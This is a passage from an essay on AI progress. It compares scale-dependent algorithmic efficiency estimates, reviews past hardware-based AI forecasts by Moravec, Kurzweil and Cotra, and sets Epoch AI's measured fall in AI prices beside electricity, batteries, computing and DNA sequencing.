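If p and q are equal, the last term is 1 and the new method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. If q is larger than p, the saving grows with compute. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended these trends to 2023 levels of compute and estimated that the switch to an early Transformer saved a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling saved a further factor of 3.7 and all the other changes a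 factor of 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360.

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. Ho's 22,000 is still about 6.5 times larger than the total. The researchers suggest that better data, methods they missed or errors in their trend lines might explain the difference.

The evidence for scale dependence is good, but the exact factors are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had about 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the estimates for 2023 extrapolate the results to about 100,000 times as much compute. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning.

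Other evidence suggests the researchers may have underestimated scale dependence. They counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other. It also cites a study in which the benefit of a data improvement shrinks with compute. In that study, filtering out poor training text helps when compute is scarce but hurts when it is plentiful.

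### Why the contributions are hard to separate

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, progress can't be divided neatly between hardware and software. Suppose that developers adopt the Transformer and then invent nothing more, but use more compute every year. Their models become more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but not relative to last year's Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that mixture-of-experts models on the historical compute trend gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to ordinary Transformers.

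That 63% gain depends on both software and hardware, because it requires the Transformer and grows only with more compute. In their figures, compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, so a gain of 63% means that efficiency rises roughly as compute to the power 0.35. A tenfold increase in compute then raises effective compute about 22-fold, with a factor of 10 from the extra operations and a factor of 2.2 from the Transformer's greater efficiency at larger scale.

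Whether hardware or algorithms improved more also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over roughly a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. At the scale of the largest models, algorithms improved far more than chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of this dependence, with A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute:

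capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose algorithm quality (A) is 100, compute (T) is 10, and capability is 100. Better algorithms add nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use them, but a tenfold rise in compute raises capability a hundredfold. Researchers who count only the extra operations would give compute much less credit than it deserves.

Another possible explanation, raised in the same work, is that developers found methods suited to large scale because they knew compute was growing and looked for such methods. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked harder for methods that save compute at any scale. The historical record can't show how many they would have found.

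Some of the overlap between hardware and software progress comes from how researchers count it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the researcher Steven Byrnes describes a developer who buys more chips, which then spend more time waiting for one another. Engineers rewrite the software until the chips are as busy as before. A researcher who counts both the extra chips and the engineers' fix as progress counts the same improvement twice.

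Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger "teacher" model, causes a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Researchers who count only the small model's compute will record a large gain in efficiency, even though the small model depended on the teacher's much larger training run.

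### The dispute over faster estimates

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Aaron Scher tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of several levels of benchmark performance. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. Ho's guess in the 2026 article, which covers all of training, including the later stages in which models learn to reason through problems before answering, is 10-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 50.

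These estimates rely on little data. Each of Scher's trends has only a handful of models, and one implies an improvement of about 30,000-fold a year. In a more extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200-million-fold in a year, so a more likely explanation is that Grok 4's developer used compute less efficiently than OpenAI. Ho still thinks fast progress is likely, because several methods with different weaknesses all give improvements of several-fold a year.

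Byrnes is more sceptical and thinks that core training methods, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would be a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds too large to believe, though Amodei may have meant only the recent rate.

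The two sides partly disagree about what counts as algorithmic progress. Byrnes puts better data in a separate category, while Ho includes it. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the measured progress came from data, although there are signs that new methods have begun to matter more. Ho finds the argument plausible but doubts that data explains everything, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

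The answer also depends on which models a researcher studies. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold among large developers, and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. For the best models, however, the researchers attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. The best model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start, while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold.

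Scher's method tracks developers who reproduce an earlier result with less compute, partly by learning from a better model, so it doesn't measure how fast the best models improve. The table gives the main estimates as yearly factors. For Hernandez and Brown and for Mertens and colleagues, I converted the totals to average yearly rates over the periods they covered.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain a year |
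|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Same period, rebuilt from experiments | 2.1× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× |
| Byrnes | Core methods since 2018, without the two largest | about 1.3× |
| Scher | Cheapest models at a fixed level | 16× |
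| Ho, 2026 | All of training | 10× |

Byrnes's test case is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better data by 8, better learning methods by 5 and better use of the chips by 2.5. If those guesses are right, hardware accounts for 28% of the fall on a logarithmic scale, and someone who looked only at chip prices would have expected nanochat to cost about $7,000.

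The dispute matters most for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress with a fixed stock of chips. They did so in 49% of simulations across the plausible range of inputs. The share was zero among the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the 20% with the fastest. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it doesn't show whether scale dependence would stop the acceleration.

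### Errors in both directions

A hardware comparison can make AI progress look much slower than it is. The performance per dollar of the machines in the earlier comparisons grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.55 a year. At a factor of 1.5, five years of growth is less than eightfold. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it grew 100,000-fold over the same period. Someone who looked only at falling chip prices would have had no reason to expect AI training to grow nearly as fast as it recently has.

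Comparing past and present hardware can make AI progress look too fast if the reader treats a multiple of computing as a multiple of ability. Chess programs used about 100 million times as much computing in 2019 as in 1957, and their ratings rose from a novice's to about 3,500. That was a large improvement, but it took eight tenfold increases in computing, each of which added a few hundred points.

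The relation between chips and AI could also change. If budgets and training times stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, and its yearly growth factor would fall from 5 to about 1.5. Using the exponent of 0.35 from above, the extra efficiency that existing methods gain from scale would fall from about 76% a year to 15%. Effective compute from these two sources would then grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of nearly ninefold. New algorithms and better data would add to both figures, but current estimates of how much they add differ by about a factor of ten.

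## Forecasts built on hardware trends

Since at least the 1970s, people have used hardware trends to predict when AI will advance, and some of these forecasts can now be checked because their dates have passed. Each forecast includes a prediction about when computers will reach a certain power or price, and another about what AI will do once they have. The first prediction can come true even if the second doesn't, so a forecaster's accuracy about hardware is not evidence that the hardware will lead to the predicted AI.

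### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The best-known early forecast comes from *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose formula Nordhaus used. Moravec thought a humanlike computer would need to do 10 trillion operations a second. He wrote that if costs kept falling as they had, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

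He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it better than most of the brain and because robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the calculation. A retina sends signals along about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes:

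1,000,000 fibres × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

That is roughly the power of a Cray-2, as Moravec (1991) points out in *The Universal Robot*. In 1988 he multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000 to estimate the whole brain's, which gave 10 trillion. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first scaled by the number of neurons and later switched to volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so by 1998 his estimate had risen to 100 trillion.

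The scaling is the weakest step. By the neuron counts in the 1998 essay, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would give one trillion calculations a second. Both versions assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the retina. Merkle, in *Brain limits*, assumes that retinal cells repeat their calculations 100 times a second instead of ten, which raises the estimate for the retina tenfold. He also estimates that about 10^16 signals a second cross the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, which is a thousand times Moravec's figure from 1988.

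Computers reached 10 trillion operations a second, Moravec's estimate of what the brain needs, ahead of his schedule. In 2003 Virginia Tech joined 1,100 Apple computers into a machine called System X, which TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists at 10.28 trillion FLOP/s on Linpack. It cost $5.2 million, according to GCN (2004). Two other machines were faster, but Virginia Tech Magazine reports that both cost more than ten times as much. The supercomputer Moravec predicted therefore arrived about six years before his deadline and at about half the price he expected. The cheaper machine he predicted also arrived early, when Sony's PlayStation 5 went on sale in 2020 for $499 with a rated peak of 10.28 trillion operations a second, though on 32-bit numbers.

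### Whether Moravec predicted humanlike AI for 2010

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky presents 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, but the work is a dialogue, and Yudkowsky invented the lines in which "Moravec" gives the date. If the real Moravec did predict 2010, his forecast failed badly, because the hardware arrived without human-level AI.

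Several readers objected in the comments. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, quoted the passage about the $10 million supercomputer and read it as a claim about hardware. He thought Moravec expected AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who skimmed the book, found predictions of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years and machines that surpass people in every important way within 50. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised his argument by 1998, after seeing ten years pass. But in the 1991 essay, three years after the book, Moravec had already predicted robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040. The readers are probably right, which means it is too early to judge Moravec's main AI forecast.

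Moravec expected a delay between the supercomputer and the AI because he thought nobody would pay for the research. In the 1998 essay he asks why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when real ones are plentiful. He expected AI research to wait until that much computing power cost about $1,000. Developers did not wait, and a leading company now spends billions of dollars on computing in a single quarter. That spending can make sense because a developer who can copy the result gets far more than one artificial human for the money. Moravec predicts such copying in the same essay, where he expects large computers to train programs once and manufacturers to copy the results into many cheap robots.

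Moravec also predicted in 1991 that "universal robots" would appear between 2000 and 2010. They would start in factories and spread to some homes, where they would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals, and they would need a computer that did about a billion operations a second. Computers that fast arrived on time, and by 2011 even a $499 iPad 2 could do about 1.5 billion FLOP/s, but the robots did not appear. Moravec had compared a billion operations a second to the brainpower of a reptile, but by 2004 he compared it to that of a guppy. He had also expected machines to get their common sense from learning to see and move, whereas language models learned much of theirs from text.

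Moravec's first forecast was wrong about both the hardware and human equivalence. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were up to a million times too slow. He argued that engineers could close the gap in ten years and that human equivalence might follow "perhaps by the next decade". He later explained that this assumed an Apollo-scale project, with a million chips working together at a cost of a few billion dollars, but nobody funded one. Ten years after the forecast, the fastest computer, the Cray-2, was still about 500 times slower than the trillion operations a second he had wanted.

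AI researchers were much further behind. Moravec recalls that their computers stayed at about a million instructions a second until around 1990, although they became much cheaper. For most of that time, a chart of computing per dollar would have shown rapid growth even though researchers' machines got no faster.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each generation of technology helps people build the next, so in his view computing grows exponentially and the growth rate itself rises. To estimate what the brain needs, Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, counts connections:

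100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second

Kurzweil's estimate of the human brain's computing speed is 2,000 times Moravec's estimate from 1988. Yudkowsky recounts that in 2001 Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match his estimate in 2023 and to have ten billion times the power of a human brain by 2049.

The first of these dates has passed without the predicted computer. The best gaming graphics card of 2023, Nvidia's RTX 4090, cost about $1,600 and had a rated peak of about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Reaching 2 × 10^16 would have taken 30 cards, costing about $48,000. This comparison favors Kurzweil because it uses peak speeds and 8-bit arithmetic and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI found for recent AI chips, closing the 48-fold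 gap will take about ten years.

The growth rate has not risen as Kurzweil expected either. His 2008 forecast required computing per dollar to grow about 2.3-fold a year, up from 1.7-fold. The 11,200-fold gain since 2005 that he reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* is between 1.6- and 1.7-fold a year, about the same as before. At 2.3-fold a year, computing per dollar would have grown millions of times over.

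Kurzweil's predicted date for human-level AI, 2029, has not yet passed. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a similar forecast, finding it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They plan for a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date even though he was wrong about the $1,000 computer. Much of the compute will have come from developers spending billions of dollars on data centres, which no one could have predicted from a chart of computing per dollar. His success would therefore be stronger evidence for his general view that AI depends on compute than for his method of calculating the date.

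Yudkowsky challenged the later part of Kurzweil's schedule at a talk in about 2004. He asked why Moore's law would continue at its usual pace once AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people were designing the chips. Kurzweil answered that the AIs' research was what would keep it at that pace. Yudkowsky's objection is strong, because human engineers produced the trend, and a forecaster can't assume that the trend will stay the same after something much faster replaces them.

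### How Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast works

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at a philanthropic foundation, published a much more detailed forecast, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train something like a brain. Training takes far more computing than running the finished system, which is what Moravec and Kurzweil had considered.

Cotra began by estimating how much compute training would need. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the report's name. Most of them assume a neural network that does about as much computing as a human brain. A larger network needs more training examples, and each example takes more compute if the AI must work for days before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for tasks of different lengths, from seconds to years. A much higher anchor is the total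 computing done by all animal brains during evolution, most of it by nematode worms. She weighted the anchors and combined them.

She then estimated how much compute a developer could afford each year by multiplying the likely budget by the compute a dollar would buy. She also allowed for algorithmic progress. The forecast date is when affordable compute reaches the required amount. Her median date was about 2050.

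If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the wait is:

years = log₁₀(compute needed / compute used now) / log₁₀(annual growth factor)

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He describes the gap in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude, and reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year but it grew about 10.7-fold. The formula gives a wait of about 22 years at the expected rate, with AI arriving in 2042, and about 12 years at the actual rate, with AI arriving in 2032. Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because she expected spending to grow more slowly once budgets became very large.

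The formula also shows why the odd choice of anchors mattered less than critics expected. If the compute requirement were a thousand times too high, the forecast date would move by about five years at Cotra's growth rate and three years at the faster rate. Moravec calculated that a similar error in his own estimate would move his date by 20 years, because he counted only the falling price of computing.

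### Alexander's review of the forecast

Alexander concludes that Cotra was largely right about compute but that her date was about twenty years too late. Developers improved AI mainly by building huge data centres, and her estimates of their spending and the price of computing were both close. The figures below come from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who checked a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, against Epoch AI's data. The expected growth in compute is implied by the other two numbers.

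| Yearly growth | Cotra expected | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error. Much of the rest arose because developers trained their models for longer, which the forecast left out.

Cotra took her estimate mainly from Hernandez and Brown's work on image recognition, which implies growth of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered it because researchers can aim directly at a fixed benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards an AI that would transform the world. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. If she had kept the 1.7-fold rate, the simple formula above would give 2038 instead of 2042, so her adjustment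 explains only part of the error. Alexander blames the rest on the choice of task. Matching an image-recognition program from 2012 was easy, and he argues that methods improve faster on harder problems.

The conclusion about algorithmic progress is less certain than the one about spending because estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much. Byrnes's estimate, which excludes gains from better data and the two largest advances, is the same as Cotra's. Anyone who prefers Byrnes's figure would have to explain the recent speed of AI progress another way.

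The "twenty years" is also provisional. Human-level AI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so he was comparing Cotra's date with forecasters' current estimates, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. This result shows how much the date depends on the inputs, but it can't show that the model is right.

Two critics noticed the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the forecast depended on a few numbers, and that its estimate of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper. Hobbhahn thought that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for some important inputs. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the one forecasters now consider most likely. Wider ranges would probably have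 raised that probability.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argues that no estimate of the brain's computing power can give a date for AI. The date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph of only the first. As researchers learn more, they need less computing, so the available computing must eventually be enough, but forecasters can't tell from the hardware when that will happen.

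Yudkowsky compares the method to a forecast based on electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. AI uses power very differently from a brain, and he thinks it uses computation just as differently. For example, neurons are slow, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another.

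Chess gives some support to his view that the requirement depends on knowledge. Moravec rated Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, as equal to a computer doing 3 trillion instructions a second, and took this as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. But hippke's experiments suggest that a chess program from 2016 could have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1994. Moravec put even expensive workstations of the mid-1990s at about 100 million instructions a second. If both are right, better software reduced the requirement about 30,000-fold.

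Carl Shulman, who studies AI forecasting, replied in the comments that hardware still deserves the most attention. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few. More computing power also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better methods. Chess programmers, for example, use modern computers to test changes to their programs. Christiano added that anyone who calls a forecasting method useless should name one with a better record.

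Yudkowsky's comparison with electricity is weaker than the rest of his argument. Researchers have measured how performance improves with computing in chess, weather forecasting and language models, which gives forecasters a reason to base predictions on computing. They have no similar reason to use the brain's power consumption of 20 watts. But the measurements apply to particular methods at particular sizes and don't show how much computing human-level AI needs, so they don't answer his main objection.

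### The dispute over new methods

Alexander gives Yudkowsky partial credit for arguing that AI would come sooner than Cotra's date, either because existing methods would work quickly or because researchers would find new ones. Alexander thinks existing methods did work quickly, but he sees no new method important enough to overturn the forecast. He accepts that progress sped up around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation on each question before answering.

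One critic replied in 2026 that this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. By the critic's estimate, GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the last. AI still improved quickly, so a forecaster who followed only training compute would have missed much of the reason. Another participant defended Cotra by arguing that the technique gave roughly two years of progress almost free but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't keep replacing larger training runs.

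The critic also rejected Alexander's defence of the anchors, which was that the very high and very low ones cancel out and leave an answer close to the most plausible one. The critic compared this to an economist's growth forecast that gives some weight to the return of Christ and some to the arrival of aliens. Even if the two cancel out, the critic argued, including them is a reason to trust the rest of the forecast less. This is a fair criticism of Cotra's method, but it doesn't explain her late date, since Alexander reports that the result hardly changes when the strange anchors are removed.

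The disagreement about new methods is harder to settle because "algorithmic progress" can include almost any improvement. If Cotra's defenders count every new technique under that heading after it appears, no discovery could prove the model wrong. Yudkowsky's position is hard to test for a different reason. The critic says his forecast was much better than Cotra's, but he predicted only that AI would arrive before her date, which would be true of any year from 2022 to 2049.

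### A small and selective record

Only two of the forecasts below have had both of their parts come due.

| Forecast | Hardware | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | A trillion operations a second within ten years: missed | Human equivalence perhaps in the 1980s: missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030: both early | Humanlike machines, probably around 2030 to 2040: open |
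| Moravec, 1991 | A billion for robots by 2010: met | Universal robots by 2010: missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999–2001 | 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 in 2023: about 50 times short | Human-level AI by 2029: open |
| Cotra, 2020 | Training compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year: somewhat low | Median of about 2050: open, probably late |

The 1976 forecast provides little evidence about whether hardware leads to AI, because the hardware never arrived. The 1991 robot forecast is a better test, because the computers arrived but the robots did not. The computing power Moravec estimated would be sufficient was not enough in practice. However, this is a single failure in a field where motors, sensors and hands also have to improve, so it is weak evidence about AI that works only with text or mathematics.

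Even if the open forecasts come true, they won't settle whether the method is reliable. A method that works half the time would get all three of three independent forecasts right one time in eight. These forecasts also aren't independent, since they all rely on the same history of cheaper computing and the same comparison with the brain.

People also remember forecasts selectively. In a 2016 review, Open Philanthropy recalls the economist Herbert Simon's prediction in the 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty. Moravec's forecast of 1988 is far better known than the one he made in 1976. Suppose twenty people each pick a different year from 2021 to 2040 for human-level AI. If it arrives in that period, one of them will be exactly right and may become famous for it, even if all twenty chose at random.

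Critics can be selective too. Yudkowsky cites a rule from the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2050 fits it exactly, and so does the 2029 date Kurzweil chose in 1999. But Kurzweil has kept that date, so it is now less than three years away. Moravec fits the rule poorly. His dates were about ten years away in 1976 and at least forty in 1988, and *Rise of the Robots* predicts that computers will start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

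Even the forecasters and their critics misremember the details. In 2004 Moravec recalled predicting a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, although his book says $1,000 by 2030. Yudkowsky says a supercomputer first reached 10 trillion operations a second in 2008, but one had done so by 2003. A fair record would need the exact wording of each forecast, collected before the outcomes were known.

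## AI prices beside those of earlier technologies

In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published the report *The plunging price of thought*, which compares the price of AI with the prices of electricity, batteries, computing and DNA sequencing. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year, faster than the average rate for any of the older technologies. Unlike comparisons of phones or broadband connections, theirs includes a measurement of AI itself.

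### How Epoch AI measured the price

The result is a quality-adjusted price, with performance fixed at a given benchmark score. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Emberson and Roodman used five benchmarks. Two test mathematics (a mock version of the American school competition AIME and the first three levels of FrontierMath), one tests science (GPQA Diamond), and two test games (chess puzzles and "mystery game" puzzles). For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date since 2023.

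They measured the cost of answering a question rather than the price of a token. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI used token prices and found they had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. Token prices can be misleading because many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model writes five times as many tokens, an answer costs half as much as before rather than a tenth.

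A model's score also depends on how much its user spends, because a longer chain of reasoning or several attempts at the same question often raise it. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, describes each model by a curve, with money, tokens or time on one axis and score on the other. The cheapest way to reach a given score could be a small model that writes a long answer or a large model that writes a short one. Researchers need to estimate each model's curve as well as its best result to find out which is cheaper.

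Roodman and Bye (2026) put the average fall in AI prices at 47% a quarter in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report. At that rate, prices fall 13-fold in a year, to about 8% of their starting level. Prices fell more slowly on the game puzzles, by 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster on mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold. Coarser evidence suggests that prices have fallen at the average pace since November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 fully available.

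Their main example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. By their estimate, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% in January 2025 at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. The 75% is adjusted for guessing:

adjusted score = (share correct − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25)

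An adjusted score of 75% therefore means that a model answered 81.25% of the questions correctly.

In the example, the price fell 725-fold in 18 months, or about 80-fold a year. At the average rate, it would have fallen only 47-fold in that time. A single price cut may explain much of the difference. Willison (2026), in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026, one day short of 18 months after the release date that Roodman and Bye give for o3. If their figure uses the new price, the fall up to the previous day was only about 145-fold. OpenAI credited the cut to more efficient software, which another of its models had helped to write. But it cut the price of another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, by only 20% on the same day, so its pricing decisions probably mattered too.

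### How much faster is 13-fold than 1.51-fold?

Roodman and Bye write that AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computing did. Dividing the two yearly factors gives a different answer:

13 / 1.51 ≈ 8.6

This is the wrong calculation, because its result depends on the length of time chosen. In a quarter, AI's price falls by a factor of 1.90 and computing's by 1.11, and the first is 1.7 times the second. In two years the factors are 169 and 2.3, and the first is 74 times the second. Dividing the logarithms avoids the problem:

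ln 13 / ln 1.51 = 2.565 / 0.412 ≈ 6.2

Doubling the period doubles both logarithms, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio of 6.2 means that, at these rates, computing takes 6.2 years to become 13 times cheaper, while AI takes one year. The table gives the corresponding figure for each technology, using the rates and periods that Pplware reported.

| Technology | Period | Annual factor | Log points a year | Years to become 13 times cheaper |
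|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in US homes | 1892–1973 | 1.05 | 5 | 53 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16 | 15 | 17 |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51 | 41 | 6.2 |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84 | 61 | 4.2 |
| AI at a fixed score | since 2023 | 13 | 256 | 1 |

Roodman and Bye's own multiples for electricity and batteries are 54 and 18, presumably because they used unrounded rates.

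Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* objects that the periods don't match, since the electricity series ends in 1973 and the computing series in 2001. Using a matching period for computing barely changes the result. The performance that a dollar of AI chips buys grew 1.49-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, and AI's price fell 6.4 times as fast. AI's price fell only about 3.5 times as fast as computing's did from 1985 to 1995, the fastest decade in Nordhaus's record.

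Hardware prices over the same period would also predict only a small part of the fall in AI prices. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for about 16% of a 13-fold yearly fall, if developers pass the whole saving on to customers.

### The fastest years of DNA sequencing

Averages over several decades include slow periods, but detailed data on AI cover only about three years, which could be an unusually fast period. A useful comparison is therefore between AI and the fastest few years of an older technology. Sequencing is the best candidate because it had the highest average rate of the four.

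Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, gives the figures up to 2022. The table shows the fastest declines in that series over one, three, four and five years, then the decline over the whole series.

| Period | Cost per genome at the start | At the end | Annual factor |
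|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 – October 2008 | $7,147,571 | $342,502 | 21 |
| April 2007 – April 2010 | $9,047,003 | $31,512 | 6.6 |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | $7,147,571 | $7,743 | 5.5 |
| April 2007 – April 2012 | $9,047,003 | $5,901 | 4.3 |
| September 2001 – May 2022 | $95,263,072 | $525 | 1.8 |

AI's price has fallen about 1.4 times as fast as DNA sequencing's did in its best three years, and 1.5 times as fast as in its best four, whereas the usual figure is four times. In its best single year, sequencing's price fell faster than AI's has on average. The comparison is somewhat unfavorable to AI because it sets sequencing's best years against all the detailed data for AI. But the AI period is partly selected too, because AI's recent fast price decline is the reason people are making these comparisons now.

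Some of the fall in sequencing costs came from a change in what NHGRI was measuring. Its figures up to October 2007 are for an older method called Sanger sequencing. From January 2008 they are for faster machines and "re-sequencing", in which researchers use an existing human genome as a guide to assemble a new one. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* explains that the cost per genome depends on changing assumptions about what researchers would find a "useful product". Starting in January 2008 avoids the biggest change, and the cost still fell 4.5-fold a year over the next four years.

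According to Pplware, Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that their price of thought combines varied and changing services, and that the products in the older series are probably more uniform. The sequencing data suggest that this difference in uniformity is smaller than it seems, at least for sequencing.

Several years of very fast decline in a price are not enough to show that the decline will last, as genome sequencing illustrates. Someone who extended the trend from October 2007 to October 2011 would have expected a genome to cost about $8 by October 2015. It cost $1,245, about 150 times as much. Between April 2012 and April 2015, the cost fell by less than a third. The earlier decline was so fast because laboratories were replacing one kind of machine with another, which they could do only once. AI developers have already made several changes of this kind and may make more, so AI prices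 need not follow the same course.

### Newer and older levels of performance

The 13-fold average also combines different rates. According to Roodman and Bye, the price of a score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, when a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. The average therefore depends partly on the mix of new and old scores the researchers include. The slower rate is below that of sequencing in its best four years, and less than four times the rate for computing.

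Roodman and Bye suggest that a company with a new capability can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors catch up. Pplware points out that the study does not test this explanation. The shape of METR's curves suggests another explanation. A model near the limit of its ability may need much more computing for each additional point, so the first model to reach a score often does so at a high cost. A slightly better model can then reach the same score with little computing, and the price drops sharply even if no company was charging a premium.

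The slowdown matters for long forecasts. If prices fell 13-fold a year, a capability that is new today would become about 370,000 times cheaper in five years. If its price instead fell by 66% a quarter at first, slowed steadily to 32% over two years and then stayed at that rate, it would become roughly 30,000 times cheaper, which is less than a tenth of the first figure. Neither forecast allows for random surprises, which Farmer and Lafond found to be larger in fast-improving technologies.

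### Training to the test

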